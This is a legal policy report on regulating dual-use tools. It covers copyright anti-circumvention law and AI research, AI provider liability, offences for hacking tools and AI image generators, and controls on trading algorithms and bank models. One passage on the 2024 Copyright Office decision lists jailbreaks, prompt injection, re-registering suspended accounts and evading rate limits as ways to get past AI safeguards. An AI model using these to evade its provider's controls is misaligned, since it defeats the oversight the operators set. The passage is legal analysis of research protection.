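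These exemptions lift only the ban on circumvention itself. Under the statute, the Librarian cannot exempt the supply of tools, and suppliers cannot use an exemption as a defence. A farmer may be allowed to bypass the software lock on his tractor to repair it, but a company that sells him a program to do so can still break the law. Many exemptions therefore mainly help people who can do the technical work themselves.

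There is some logic to banning the sale of circumvention tools even for exempt uses. An exemption covers a particular person doing a particular thing, but a program can be copied and passed to anyone. If a company could sell lock-breaking software to lecturers, the software would soon reach people who wanted to pirate films. But the ban also makes the exemptions much less useful than they look on paper. Congress did write a few permanent exceptions into the statute, for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing, and these allow some toolmaking under strict conditions.

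### The 2024 decision on AI research

In the round that ended in October 2024, AI researchers asked for an exemption to test how trustworthy AI systems are. The existing exemption for security research might not cover them, because they also look for problems such as discrimination, inaccuracy and synthetic intimate images. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote in support of legal protection for this research. The Librarian acknowledged the research's value but refused the exemption.

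The refusal was better news for the researchers than it sounds. Part of the Copyright Office's reasoning was that common testing methods do not breach section 1201 in the first place, so nobody needs an exemption to use them. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy list three such methods:

- using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads) to get past a system's safeguards;
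- opening a new account after the provider has suspended the old one;
- getting round limits on how quickly a user can send requests.

The Office did not consider that these methods circumvented a lock on access to software. By the same reasoning, publishing a collection of jailbreak prompts is probably not supplying a circumvention tool. The section protects access to copyrighted works, and a model's refusal to explain how to make a weapon serves a different purpose.

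Geiger and Chopra are advocates whose allies had asked for this clarification, so they have some reason to present it as a success. They nevertheless admit that a researcher who breaks encryption to examine a model for bias may still violate section 1201, and that other laws, including the main federal anti-hacking statute, could apply to any of the three methods. They also say the Office's opinion would help a researcher in court but would not have the force of an exemption.

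### Claims against AI providers

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Much of the case concerns the companies' own copying of articles to train their models. The newspaper also claimed contributory infringement, arguing that the companies share responsibility if users infringe by getting ChatGPT to reproduce articles.

The defence relied on *Sony*. Microsoft compared language models with the video recorder and argued that knowing some customers might infringe was not enough to make it liable when the product had many lawful uses. On 4 April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein in New York refused to dismiss the claim. He found it plausible that the companies knew, or had reason to know, that users were infringing, because the newspaper had contacted them about its concerns and had filed many examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. At that stage Stein had to assume the newspaper's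 allegations were true, so he did not decide whether anyone had infringed.

In California, music publishers brought similar claims against Anthropic over song lyrics. In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee dismissed the secondary-liability claims because the publishers had not adequately alleged that anyone other than their own investigators had used the model to infringe. The publishers rewrote the complaint, and in October she let the claims proceed. A supplier cannot be secondarily liable unless a user infringes, and a copyright owner may find such infringement hard to prove at the start of a case because users' conversations with a model are private.

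Both rulings came before *Cox* and relied on knowledge in a way the Supreme Court has since rejected. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* notes that the decision could matter for generative AI services, although the justices did not discuss them. Copyright owners will now need evidence that an AI company encouraged infringement or built its service for it. It will be hard to show that a general model was built for infringement. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain that developers do not train such models for one task, and people use the same model for children's stories, legal documents and computer code. A model with so many uses easily passes the *Sony* test.

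AI companies differ from Cox in two ways that could still matter. The first is that a company that hosts a model can see each request and the account it came from, whereas Cox saw only that somebody on a connection had shared a song. On Sotomayor's view, that knowledge might sometimes be enough to infer intent, but only two justices took that view.

The other difference is the source of the copied work. Cox carried songs that its subscribers already had, but when a model reproduces an article from memory, the user supplies only a prompt and the company's computers produce the text. In *Sony*, Stevens used a similar distinction to explain an old case about an unauthorised film of *Ben Hur*: the film's producer had supplied the work itself, while Sony had supplied only a machine that could copy what viewers chose to record. A company whose model has memorised an article resembles the producer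 in supplying the work, and resembles Sony in supplying a tool whose output depends on what its users choose to do.

Copyright owners can use this difference to argue that the AI company itself makes the copy and so infringes directly. Direct infringement requires neither intent nor knowledge, and *Cox* did not change the law on it. The company can reply that the user made the copy by choosing what to ask for, as a customer does at a self-service photocopier.

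A company that hosts a model can also still be vicariously liable, since it can block requests and close accounts. The copyright owner would have to prove that the company profits directly from the infringement. This is difficult if every subscriber pays the same fee, but easier if people subscribe because they want the copied material. A developer who only publishes model weights can't control how people use them, just as Sony couldn't control how people used a Betamax after it was sold.

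### One image model under both rules

Suppose a company hosts a model that draws whatever users describe and charges ten cents a picture. Most customers make birthday cards, product sketches and illustrations. Some ask for a well-known film studio's characters and sell the pictures on T-shirts, which infringes the studio's copyright.

The studio's contributory claim should fail as long as the company advertises the model only as a drawing tool, because the model has plenty of lawful uses and the company has not encouraged anyone to infringe. After *Cox*, even 100,000 notices about the T-shirts would not change that. The notices might help with a vicarious claim, because the company earns ten cents from each infringing picture and the notices would show it which requests it could block.

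Now suppose the company runs an advertisement that names the studio and promises "all your favourite characters, without paying for a licence". The model's weights have not changed, but the advertisement shows the kind of purpose that the Supreme Court found in *Grokster*. If customers respond by making infringing pictures, the company is liable for them, and the birthday cards are no defence. Its failure to filter the characters' names and its income from each picture would strengthen the studio's case, though they would not have been enough without the advertisement. The company would still not be liable for pictures that did not infringe, such as a parody that qualifies as fair use.

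Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery made a similar allegation in September 2025, when they sued the Chinese company MiniMax over its video generator. They said MiniMax had used their characters in its advertising and promoted the service as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket".

Neither version of the image model is illegal under section 1201, because the model draws pictures and does not break digital locks. The advertisement promotes copying, but the marketing test covers only products marketed for circumvention.

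The company would probably violate section 1201 if it added a feature that decrypted films from a streaming service so that users could give the model exact frames. The section applies to components as well as whole products, so a court could consider the feature separately from the model. The feature's main purpose would be to bypass the service's encryption, and the model's many lawful uses would not excuse that. Supplying the feature would probably still be illegal even if the company removed the advertisement, filtered every character's name and sold only to film lecturers.

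## Criminal law on hacking tools and image generators

A misuse-of-tools offence makes it a crime to make, supply or possess a tool for use in another crime, whether or not that crime takes place. In England, someone who sets out with a crowbar to use in a burglary commits an offence before reaching the house. Similar offences cover hacking software, and the UK has recently extended the idea to AI models that generate illegal images. The design test in section 1201, the American copyright ban on tools for breaking digital locks, works in much the same way.

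An offence of this kind lets police act before an intrusion happens and before the program spreads. But security testers rely on many of the same programs. Whether they break the law depends on how it defines the tool and what it requires the accused to have known or intended.

### Four ways to write the offence

The Council of Europe opened its Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in 2001. Article 6 covers devices, including programs, that someone "designed or adapted primarily" for crimes such as illegal access or interception. According to the convention's official commentary, the drafters rejected limiting the article to tools made exclusively for crime because prosecutors would have struggled to prove a case. They also rejected covering every tool, since guilt would then have depended entirely on the accused person's intent. They expected the word "primarily" to exclude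 most dual-use tools. Article 6 also exempts authorised testing, and countries can opt out of most of the article.

Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, in force since 2008, applies regardless of what a tool was designed for. It covers any "article", which includes any program or electronic data, according to UNODC's *3A Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in offence*. Supplying an article is an offence if the supplier intends it to be used for a computer crime or, under the current text in *Computer misuse offences*, supplies it "believing that it is likely to be used" for one.

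Germany added section 202c to its Criminal Code in 2007. It punishes people who prepare to illegally access or intercept data by making or passing on programs "whose purpose" is to commit such a crime. The wording left open whether this meant the purpose of the programmer, the seller or the user.

Since 1968, American law has banned making, possessing, selling or advertising a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for listening in secretly. A Senate committee gave the examples of a transmitter in a martini olive and a microphone disguised as a cufflink. An ordinary microphone does not qualify just because it is small enough to hide. Prosecutors have also used the ban against software. In 2014 the man behind StealthGenie, an app that secretly monitored calls and messages on another person's phone, pleaded guilty to selling and advertising it, and a court fined him $500,000.

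| Law | Tool test | Mental element |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Designed or adapted primarily for a computer crime | Intent that someone use it for such a crime |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | None: any program or data can qualify | Intent that it be used for a computer crime or, for suppliers, belief that this is likely |
| German Criminal Code, section 202c | The program's purpose is illegal access or interception | Intent to prepare such a crime |
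| US interception device ban, 18 U.S.C. § 2512 | Design makes it primarily useful for secret interception | Knowing, or having reason to know, that the design has this effect |

### A network scanner under each law

Suppose a programmer writes a network scanner, a program that sends test messages to every machine on a network and lists which answer and what software they run. Administrators use the list to find machines that need updating, and intruders use it to choose a target. A stranger emails her to ask for a copy without giving a reason, and she sends one.

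She has committed no crime under a law that follows Article 6 closely, because she did not design the scanner primarily for intrusion. The American ban does not apply either, because the scanner reads replies to its own messages and does not intercept anyone else's communications. Section 202c could have worried a German programmer in 2007 because intruders use scanners, but Germany's Constitutional Court has since interpreted it more narrowly.

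In the UK, the programmer's guilt depends on what she believed about the stranger. If she never considered whether he was likely to commit a crime, she lacked the required belief, and carelessness is not enough. If he had emailed her that he wanted to get into his former employer's payroll system, she would probably be guilty under section 3A, even if he never ran the program. The email would not change what she had designed the scanner for, so it would still fall outside the tool test in Article 6. A prosecutor in a country with only the Article 6 offence might charge her with assisting the intrusion, but usually only if he had at least attempted it.

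A belief test is harder to apply when a programmer posts the scanner online for anyone to download. She may be certain that a few of the thousands of people who download it will misuse it, without believing that any particular one will. Section 3A does not define "likely", so prosecutors have had to work out how much misuse is enough.

### The German ruling of 2009

Several people, including the head of an IT security company and a professor, challenged section 202c in the Federal Constitutional Court because they feared it had made ordinary security work a crime. On 18 May 2009 the court declined to hear their complaints because, properly read, the section did not put them at risk.

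The court held that the section covers a program only if someone wrote or modified it with the aim that people use it to commit the offences, and if there is outward evidence of that aim, such as the program's form or the way its supplier advertises it. Being suitable for crime, even particularly suitable, is not enough, so dual-use tools fall outside the section.

The complainants also worked with real malicious programs, which could meet this test. The court answered that a tester who obtains such a program to examine a system with its owner's permission is not preparing a crime. Tools that are harmless by design are therefore exempt for everyone, while malicious ones are exempt only for people without criminal intent.

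The court refused the complaints without a full judgment, so its reading does not formally bind other German courts. That reading is still the most authoritative guide to the section, and it brings German law close to Article 6.

### What UK prosecutors look for

The UK relied on guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which decides whether to bring charges in England and Wales. The CPS recognises that a legitimate security industry makes dual-use tools, and it tells prosecutors to look for criminal intent. To judge whether a tool was likely to be misused, prosecutors consider what it does and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. A supplier who sent the tool to a closed list of vetted professionals is in a stronger position than one who posted it openly.

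Prosecutors also consider whether:

- someone developed the tool solely to commit computer crimes;
- legitimate sellers offer it widely;
- many people have installed it for lawful purposes.

These questions restore much of the design test that Parliament left out. They protect the maker of an established scanner better than they protect a student who has just published a new one, which has no lawful customers yet. The guidance is only a policy for prosecutors, so the CPS can revise it without a vote in Parliament, and a court can convict someone who should not have been charged under it.

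### Prosecutions and deterred research

Prosecutors bring only a few dozen cases under the whole Computer Misuse Act in a typical year, and only some of those are under section 3A. German police publish their main figures for section 202c under a heading that also includes completed data theft. The offences may still be useful despite the low numbers, because prosecutors who can show that someone broke into a system have less need to charge that person over the tool.

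The known cases mostly involve people who sold attack tools to criminals. As a teenager, Adam Mudd created Titanium Stresser, a paid service that flooded websites with traffic until they stopped working. Customers used it for more than 1.7 million attacks. In 2016 he admitted offences including one under section 3A. The following year he received two years' detention, which the Court of Appeal reduced to 21 months. Mudd also ran the service himself, so the case did not test how the law treats someone who only publishes code. The American prosecutions of people who developed cryptocurrency mixers, which hide where payments come from, raise that question more directly.

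Researchers did change their behaviour, at least in Germany. In July 2007 Michael Rossberg gave up his leading role in KisMAC, a program for finding and testing wireless networks, because of section 202c, and the program survived under a developer outside Germany. In 2008 the editor of the computer magazine *iX* reported himself to prosecutors for distributing a disc of security tools with an issue. The prosecutors declined to pursue the case, which suggests that the risk of prosecution was smaller than programmers had feared.

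In a 2020 survey by the CyberUp campaign, which wants to reform the UK's Computer Misuse Act, four in five security professionals said they worried about breaking the law in their work. The survey is weak evidence about section 3A, which covers hacking tools, because the campaign had an interest in the result and many of its complaints concern the separate offence of unauthorised access.

### AI models made to produce abuse images

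The UK's new offence on child sexual abuse images responds to a trade in specialised AI models. Offenders train general image models further to produce abuse images, sometimes of a particular child, and sell the resulting models, according to the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026). Previous law banned the images but not the models. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to remove them, discovered a page linking to models that generate images of 128 named victims.

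Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer one. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover both a file of model weights and a hosted model. The maximum sentence is five years. Parallel sections cover Northern Ireland and Scotland. The Act also extends an existing offence of possessing advice on child abuse to cover advice on creating these images.

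Unlike section 3A, the offence does not require prosecutors to prove that a person who possesses the model intends or expects anyone to use it. The accused must instead prove a defence, such as:

- having neither known nor had cause to suspect what the thing was;
- having received it without asking and not kept it for an unreasonable time;
- having acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

The first two do not protect someone who made or adapted the model. An internet company that unknowingly stores such a model for a user is protected if it removes it promptly after finding out.

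The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but most of its provisions, including this offence (section 72), take effect only when ministers set a date. Ministers brought a first group into force on 29 June, as the law firm DWF explains in *Crime and Policing Act 2026: New powers, new risks* (2026). Section 72 was not in that group, and in late August the official text still marked it as "prospective", or not yet in force.

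In October, Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) described the offence as existing law but gave no start date. Confirming whether it is in force in December 2026 therefore requires checking for later commencement regulations. Until the offence takes effect, prosecutors have to rely on the older laws against the images themselves.

The charity's figures show a clear need for action, although they count only what analysts find, not everything offenders make. IWF (2026) found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Free Press Journal puts the totals at 6,310 for the half-year and just over 4,500 for 2025.

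### Permission to test a model

The obvious way to test whether an image model can produce abuse images is to ask it for one, but if the model's safeguards fail, the tester has created an illegal image. In November 2025 the UK government told the House of Lords that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" from such tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

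Earlier that month, the government had proposed to solve this by letting "authorised testers", including technology companies and child safety charities, examine models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, extended the plan to tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

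The Act lets the Secretary of State make regulations that can provide defences for authorised people, but it does not itself authorise any company or charity. Passing the Act therefore did not make these tests legally safe. A tester without authorisation could argue that the work was meant to prevent crime, but would have to prove it after being charged.

Authorisation in advance is more useful to a company's lawyers than a defence they can raise only in court. It also means that ministers decide who may test, so an independent researcher could find it harder to get permission than a large developer. The scheme permits tests but does not require any developer to run them. The IWF wants legislation that would require companies to build safer AI models.

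### Tools that create fake nude images

The UK has dealt separately with fake intimate images of adults. In January 2026 people used xAI's chatbot Grok to "undress" women and children in thousands of pictures, according to The Independent's *What to know about UK legal changes*. The government responded by bringing forward the start date of an offence that Parliament had already passed. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) made it a crime from 6 February to create a fake intimate image of an adult or ask someone else to create one.

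The ban on the tools themselves followed on 29 June, when section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act came into force. Anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers a thing for use as a generator of fake intimate images faces up to three years in prison. Possession is not an offence under this section.

It is enough for prosecutors to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier was providing the thing for this use. They do not have to prove what the supplier privately intended. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) presented the offence as a ban on "nudification tools". A seller who calls an app a photo editor but advertises it with before-and-after pictures of undressed women could hardly use the name as a defence.

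The supplier has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool to make these images without the subject's consent. Lack of consent is not an element of the offence itself, so a service for adults who want such pictures of themselves could fall within it. To rely on the defence, the service would have to show that it checked whose photographs its customers uploaded.

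Companies that supply general chatbots are harder to prosecute. Thousands of abusive pictures show that a model can make them and that its safeguards are poor, but prosecutors would still have to show that the company was supplying the model for that use. It would help their case if the company had promoted a feature for making sexual images. In October 2026, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police advice on the offence, but the advice is non-statutory and does not bind the courts.

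### The EU ban

The European Union amended the AI Act, its main law on AI systems, to ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, which gave companies about four months to prepare.

The AI Act regulates companies and other organisations that provide AI systems or use them professionally. It punishes prohibited practices with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The British offences can lead to prison and also apply to individuals. In the EU, a person who makes a fake nude picture at home for private reasons falls mainly under national criminal law. But regulators can act against a provider without having to prove that one of its employees committed a crime.

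### Specialised and general models

A model trained to produce child abuse images fits a misuse-of-tools offence well. Its training data and the seller's description of it are evidence of its purpose. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to keep a copy, whereas many administrators rely on network scanners for lawful work. Legislators can therefore ban possession of the model and make narrow exceptions for police and testers.

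A general image model has many lawful uses, even if it can also produce an illegal picture. If that ability alone made it an illegal generator, students and designers could be committing a crime by keeping it on their computers. The words "for use for creating" in section 72 therefore have to mean something narrower than capability, as "purpose" does in the German ruling.

The Home Office says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The offence is not aimed at developers in general, but the Act contains no general exemption for them. A developer that trained a model to produce abuse images would be guilty. Ordinary developers rely on the purpose test for protection, and courts have yet to settle how that test applies to a model.

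### When someone else modifies the model

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model that draws whatever users describe. A stranger downloads it, trains it further to produce abuse images and posts the new version. Once section 72 is in force, the stranger commits an offence by adapting the model, and anyone who knowingly downloads the new version commits one by possessing it. If the stranger posts only a small add-on file that changes how the original behaves, that file could also be an illegal generator, because the offence covers things that "facilitate" creating the images.

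The original company has probably committed no offence, even if it knew that someone was likely to do this. It made its model for general use, and the stranger's work does not change the copies it supplies. Under a rule like section 3A, the same knowledge could make the company liable, because supplying a tool in the belief that criminals are likely to use it can be an offence. Parliament's choice of a tool test for image generators therefore greatly affects developers who publish weights.

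The answer is less clear if the stranger removes all the model's safeguards but does not train it on illegal material. Some people want an unrestricted model for lawful fiction or art, so a prosecutor would need other evidence that the stranger had adapted it for abuse images, such as the forum where the file appeared or the examples posted with it.

With a hosted model, a third party might instead build a "nudifier" app that sends customers' photographs to the provider's servers. The app's seller would be the obvious defendant under section 99, but the provider can see the requests and close the seller's account. To convict the provider, prosecutors would first have to show that it was supplying its service for this use. If it had knowingly let the app continue, it would then struggle to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps. A company that has published its weights has no account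 to close, so its defence would rest mainly on the precautions it took before release.

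## Trading algorithms in financial markets

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of a trading program for 45 minutes, which cost it more than $460 million. The program was legal and nobody had meant any harm, so a misuse-of-tools offence would not have applied. Knight had still broken the law, because financial regulators place operator duties on firms that run trading software. An operator duty legally requires whoever runs a system to test, monitor and limit it, and to be able to stop it.

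### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In October 2013, Knight settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the failure began in a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges.

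SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing Power Peg again. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. The new code reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician forgot to install the new code on one of them, where the setting still started Power Peg.

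That server handled 212 customer orders on the morning of 1 August and sent millions of orders in response, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them.

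The SEC's findings identify a missing control at each step.

| What happened | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| In 2005 Knight moved the counter out of Power Peg | A written rule to retest old code after changing it |
| In July 2012 a technician missed the eighth server | A second technician to check the installation |
| From 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" | A procedure for treating such messages as alerts |
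| After the market opened, SMARS kept sending orders that customers no longer needed | An automatic comparison of orders entering and leaving SMARS, with a halt if they did not match |
| Unexplained shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit | A firm-wide capital limit that blocked new orders automatically |
| Engineers removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which activated Power Peg there too | Clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |

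A review by a second technician would have been the cheapest of these controls, but it would have caught only this kind of error. A capital limit would have stopped the orders whatever their cause. Knight's tool for monitoring its positions only displayed them, so a person had to watch the screen, know the limits from memory and decide what to do. The figures also lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

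Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss. Knight needed emergency investment within days of the failure and merged with a rival the following year.

### Limits before an order leaves

Exchanges accept orders only from their members, which are mostly brokers. Before 2010, some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders under the broker's identification and didn't check those orders before they reached the exchange. The SEC ended this practice with the Market Access Rule (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, 2010). The rule covers a broker's own trading as well as its customers'.

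A broker must have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if the order would break a preset credit or capital limit, has an implausible price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. Suppose a broker gives a trading firm a limit of $50 million, and the firm already has $48 million in use. If the firm's algorithm tries to buy another $3 million of shares, the broker's system can reject the order without any information about how the algorithm works or why it placed the order.

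These controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a customer cannot switch them off to trade a fraction of a second faster. A broker may delegate some regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, to another registered broker that knows the final customer better.

Each year the broker must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. In March 2012, five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC considered the certificate defective but accepted that the wording was an honest mistake.

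The review behind the certificate was a more serious problem. Compliance staff had listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself failed. Certification gives a chief executive a personal reason to ask about risks, but it does little if the staff who prepare the answer check only that existing controls work.

### The European rules

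The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018. It regulates both the orders that trading algorithms send and how firms develop and change those algorithms. The detailed duties are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept in its own law after leaving the EU.

A firm must test a new algorithm in an environment separate from its live systems. A person designated by senior management must approve the launch. The firm must then introduce the algorithm cautiously, with limits such as caps on the number of securities it trades, the size of its orders and the number of exchanges it uses.

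While the algorithm is running, both the trader in charge and independent risk staff must monitor it in real time. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. As in the United States, the firm must apply automatic limits to orders before sending them. It must also be able to immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange, which the regulation calls "kill functionality".

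A cancel-all function cannot undo trades, and most of the harm at Knight came from orders that other traders had already accepted. Cancelling the remaining orders would have helped only if Knight had also stopped SMARS from sending more.

Every year the firm must assess its own systems against the regulation. Its risk staff write a validation report, internal auditors check it, and senior management approves it. The firm must correct any faults identified in the report. It must also stress-test its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest volume of trades it handled in the previous six months. The self-assessment covers algorithms the firm bought, so the firm cannot leave responsibility with the seller.

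Regulators can at any time ask the firm to describe its trading strategies, limits and tests. A description is easier to read than code and reveals fewer secrets, but it may be wrong. Knight's written description of its controls initially omitted one of its main trading groups, and it still omitted another desk nearly a year after the rule took effect.

### Registering the people who design algorithms

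American regulators also wanted somebody at each firm to be accountable for the design of its algorithms, so FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires some designers to register. The notice listed in FINRA's *Market Access Rule* covers people involved in the "design, development or significant modification" of trading strategies. Since January 2017, employees primarily responsible for this work, and those who supervise it day to day, have had to pass an examination for securities traders.

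Junior programmers need not register if a registered person directs their work. FINRA wanted each firm to have at least one person who understood both the trading strategy and the code and could judge whether the finished program would obey the rules. A firm that buys a standard program and does not significantly change it need not register anyone as the program's designer, but it must still supervise how it uses the program.

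FINRA's requirement covers people who work for its member firms, so it usually doesn't cover an independent developer who sells software to traders. A company that sells trading signals may still have to register on other grounds, as in *Vartuli*.

### The proposal to inspect source code

In November 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which would have required many trading firms to register, limit their orders and keep every version of their source code. Officials from the CFTC or the Justice Department could have inspected the code without a subpoena, a formal demand that the recipient can challenge in court.

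After a market disruption, investigators need to know exactly what a program did, and a firm that has overwritten the old version cannot show them. The CFTC therefore had a practical reason to want the code, but its proposal treated source code like ordinary business records, which firms must show to inspectors on request.

Trading firms objected that their code was their most valuable secret. Unlike ordinary records of past activity, the code could let a rival predict what a firm would do next. The firms also doubted that the government could store the code safely. Officials had disclosed the theft of millions of federal personnel files a few months earlier. Christopher Giancarlo, then a commissioner, argued that owners should not lose the protection of a subpoena requirement merely because they traded by computer.

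In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise under which the commissioners would have to approve each request for code. It still did not require a subpoena, and Giancarlo voted against it. He became acting chairman two months later, and the proposal never took effect.

Routine inspection probably would not have prevented the failure at Knight. The new code was correct, and seven of the eight servers ran it properly. An inspector might have noticed the leftover Power Peg code, but would have had to check the servers themselves to find that one still ran the old version. The case for keeping past versions for investigators was much stronger than the case for letting officials read them without a subpoena.

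In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal and adopted three principles for futures exchanges.

- An exchange must have rules for its traders that prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading.
- It must put all electronic orders through its own checks before they can trade.
- It must promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions to its trading platform.

The CFTC dropped its plan for detailed duties on trading firms and relied on the exchanges to control the firms. Exchanges can change their limits faster than a federal agency can amend a rule. But they earn fees from heavy trading, so they have some reason to be lenient. Commissioner Rostin Behnam dissented from the final rule because he thought it only required exchanges to do what they were already doing.

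### The prosecution of Jitesh Thakkar

In *United States v. Thakkar*, prosecutors tried to hold a developer criminally responsible for a client's trading. Jitesh Thakkar ran a small software company near Chicago. The client, Navinder Sarao, was a British futures trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept them. A large false order to sell can make other traders expect the price to fall, and the spoofer profits from their reaction.

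Thakkar's company wrote a program for Sarao with a "back-of-book" function. When orders have the same price, exchanges generally fill the earliest first. Whenever a new order joined the queue behind Sarao's, the program slightly changed the size of his order, which sent it to the back again. Other traders could still see the order, but it was less likely to trade.

Prosecutors charged Thakkar in 2018 with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting Sarao's spoofing. They had to show that he knew of Sarao's plan and meant to help. Thakkar's lawyers said he had built what a client ordered without knowing the client would use it illegally.

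Sarao testified for the prosecution at the trial in April 2019. The judge then dismissed the conspiracy charge because prosecutors had not produced evidence that the two men had agreed to spoof. The jury could not agree on the remaining charges, though most jurors reportedly favoured acquittal, and prosecutors dropped the case later that month.

The case shows how much harder it can be to convict a developer than a trader, although a hung jury sets no precedent and the CFTC had brought a separate civil suit. The exchange had records of every order Sarao placed and cancelled, while the evidence about Thakkar depended on what he had understood from a client's requests. Prosecutors would have had less to prove under a law like the UK's section 3A, which covers suppliers who believed misuse was likely.

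### How banks check their models

Banks use statistical models to choose borrowers, estimate losses and look for money laundering. A faulty model can cause losses for months before anyone notices, so automatic limits on single transactions do not help much. American bank regulators instead issued guidance in 2011 on how banks should manage model risk, the danger of losing money through decisions based on a model's output.

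The central idea was that people other than the builders should check a model. Under the 2011 guidance, validators generally should not have developed the model, should not use it, and should have no stake in its approval. Someone who has spent a year building a lending model has a reason to overlook its weaknesses, as does a manager whose bonus depends on making more loans.

The regulators replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea under the name "effective challenge". The people who review a model need the expertise to criticise it, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. But the new guidance puts less weight on the reviewers' position in the organisation and more on how rigorous their review is.

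Validation has three parts. Suppose a bank builds a model to predict how many borrowers will default. Validators first check whether the model's data and assumptions make sense. They then compare its predictions with actual defaults. If the model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 4% did, the bank may need to recalibrate or rebuild it. Finally, the bank keeps monitoring the model, because one that worked when interest rates were low may fail after they rise.

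Under the guidance, a bank should generally validate a model before first using it. If the bank needs the model urgently, it can start earlier with limits on its use or closer monitoring. The guidance also covers models bought from vendors, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret. The bank can still study how the model performs on its own customers.

The new guidance is weaker than the old in several respects. The consultancy Management Solutions (2026) notes that the 2011 text had no size threshold, while the new version is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new version also states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. Banks had relied heavily on the old framework, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model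 Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), so many will probably keep much of it out of habit.

### Generative AI and AI agents in banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the April guidance with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The guidance covers AI models other than generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that these excluded systems are "novel and rapidly evolving".

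The exclusion meant that detailed guidance covered a bank's simple credit-scoring formula but not an AI agent that could move customers' money. The regulators said only that a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for such systems, and that they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI agents themselves.

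Examiners were asking about these systems anyway. Reuters reported in June that they wanted to know whether banks had "kill switches" and how banks supervised AI vendors (CNA, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). By October, regulators were asking more specific questions about how banks approved and recorded the actions of AI agents, what kept the agents within their authority, and how a bank could shut them down (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

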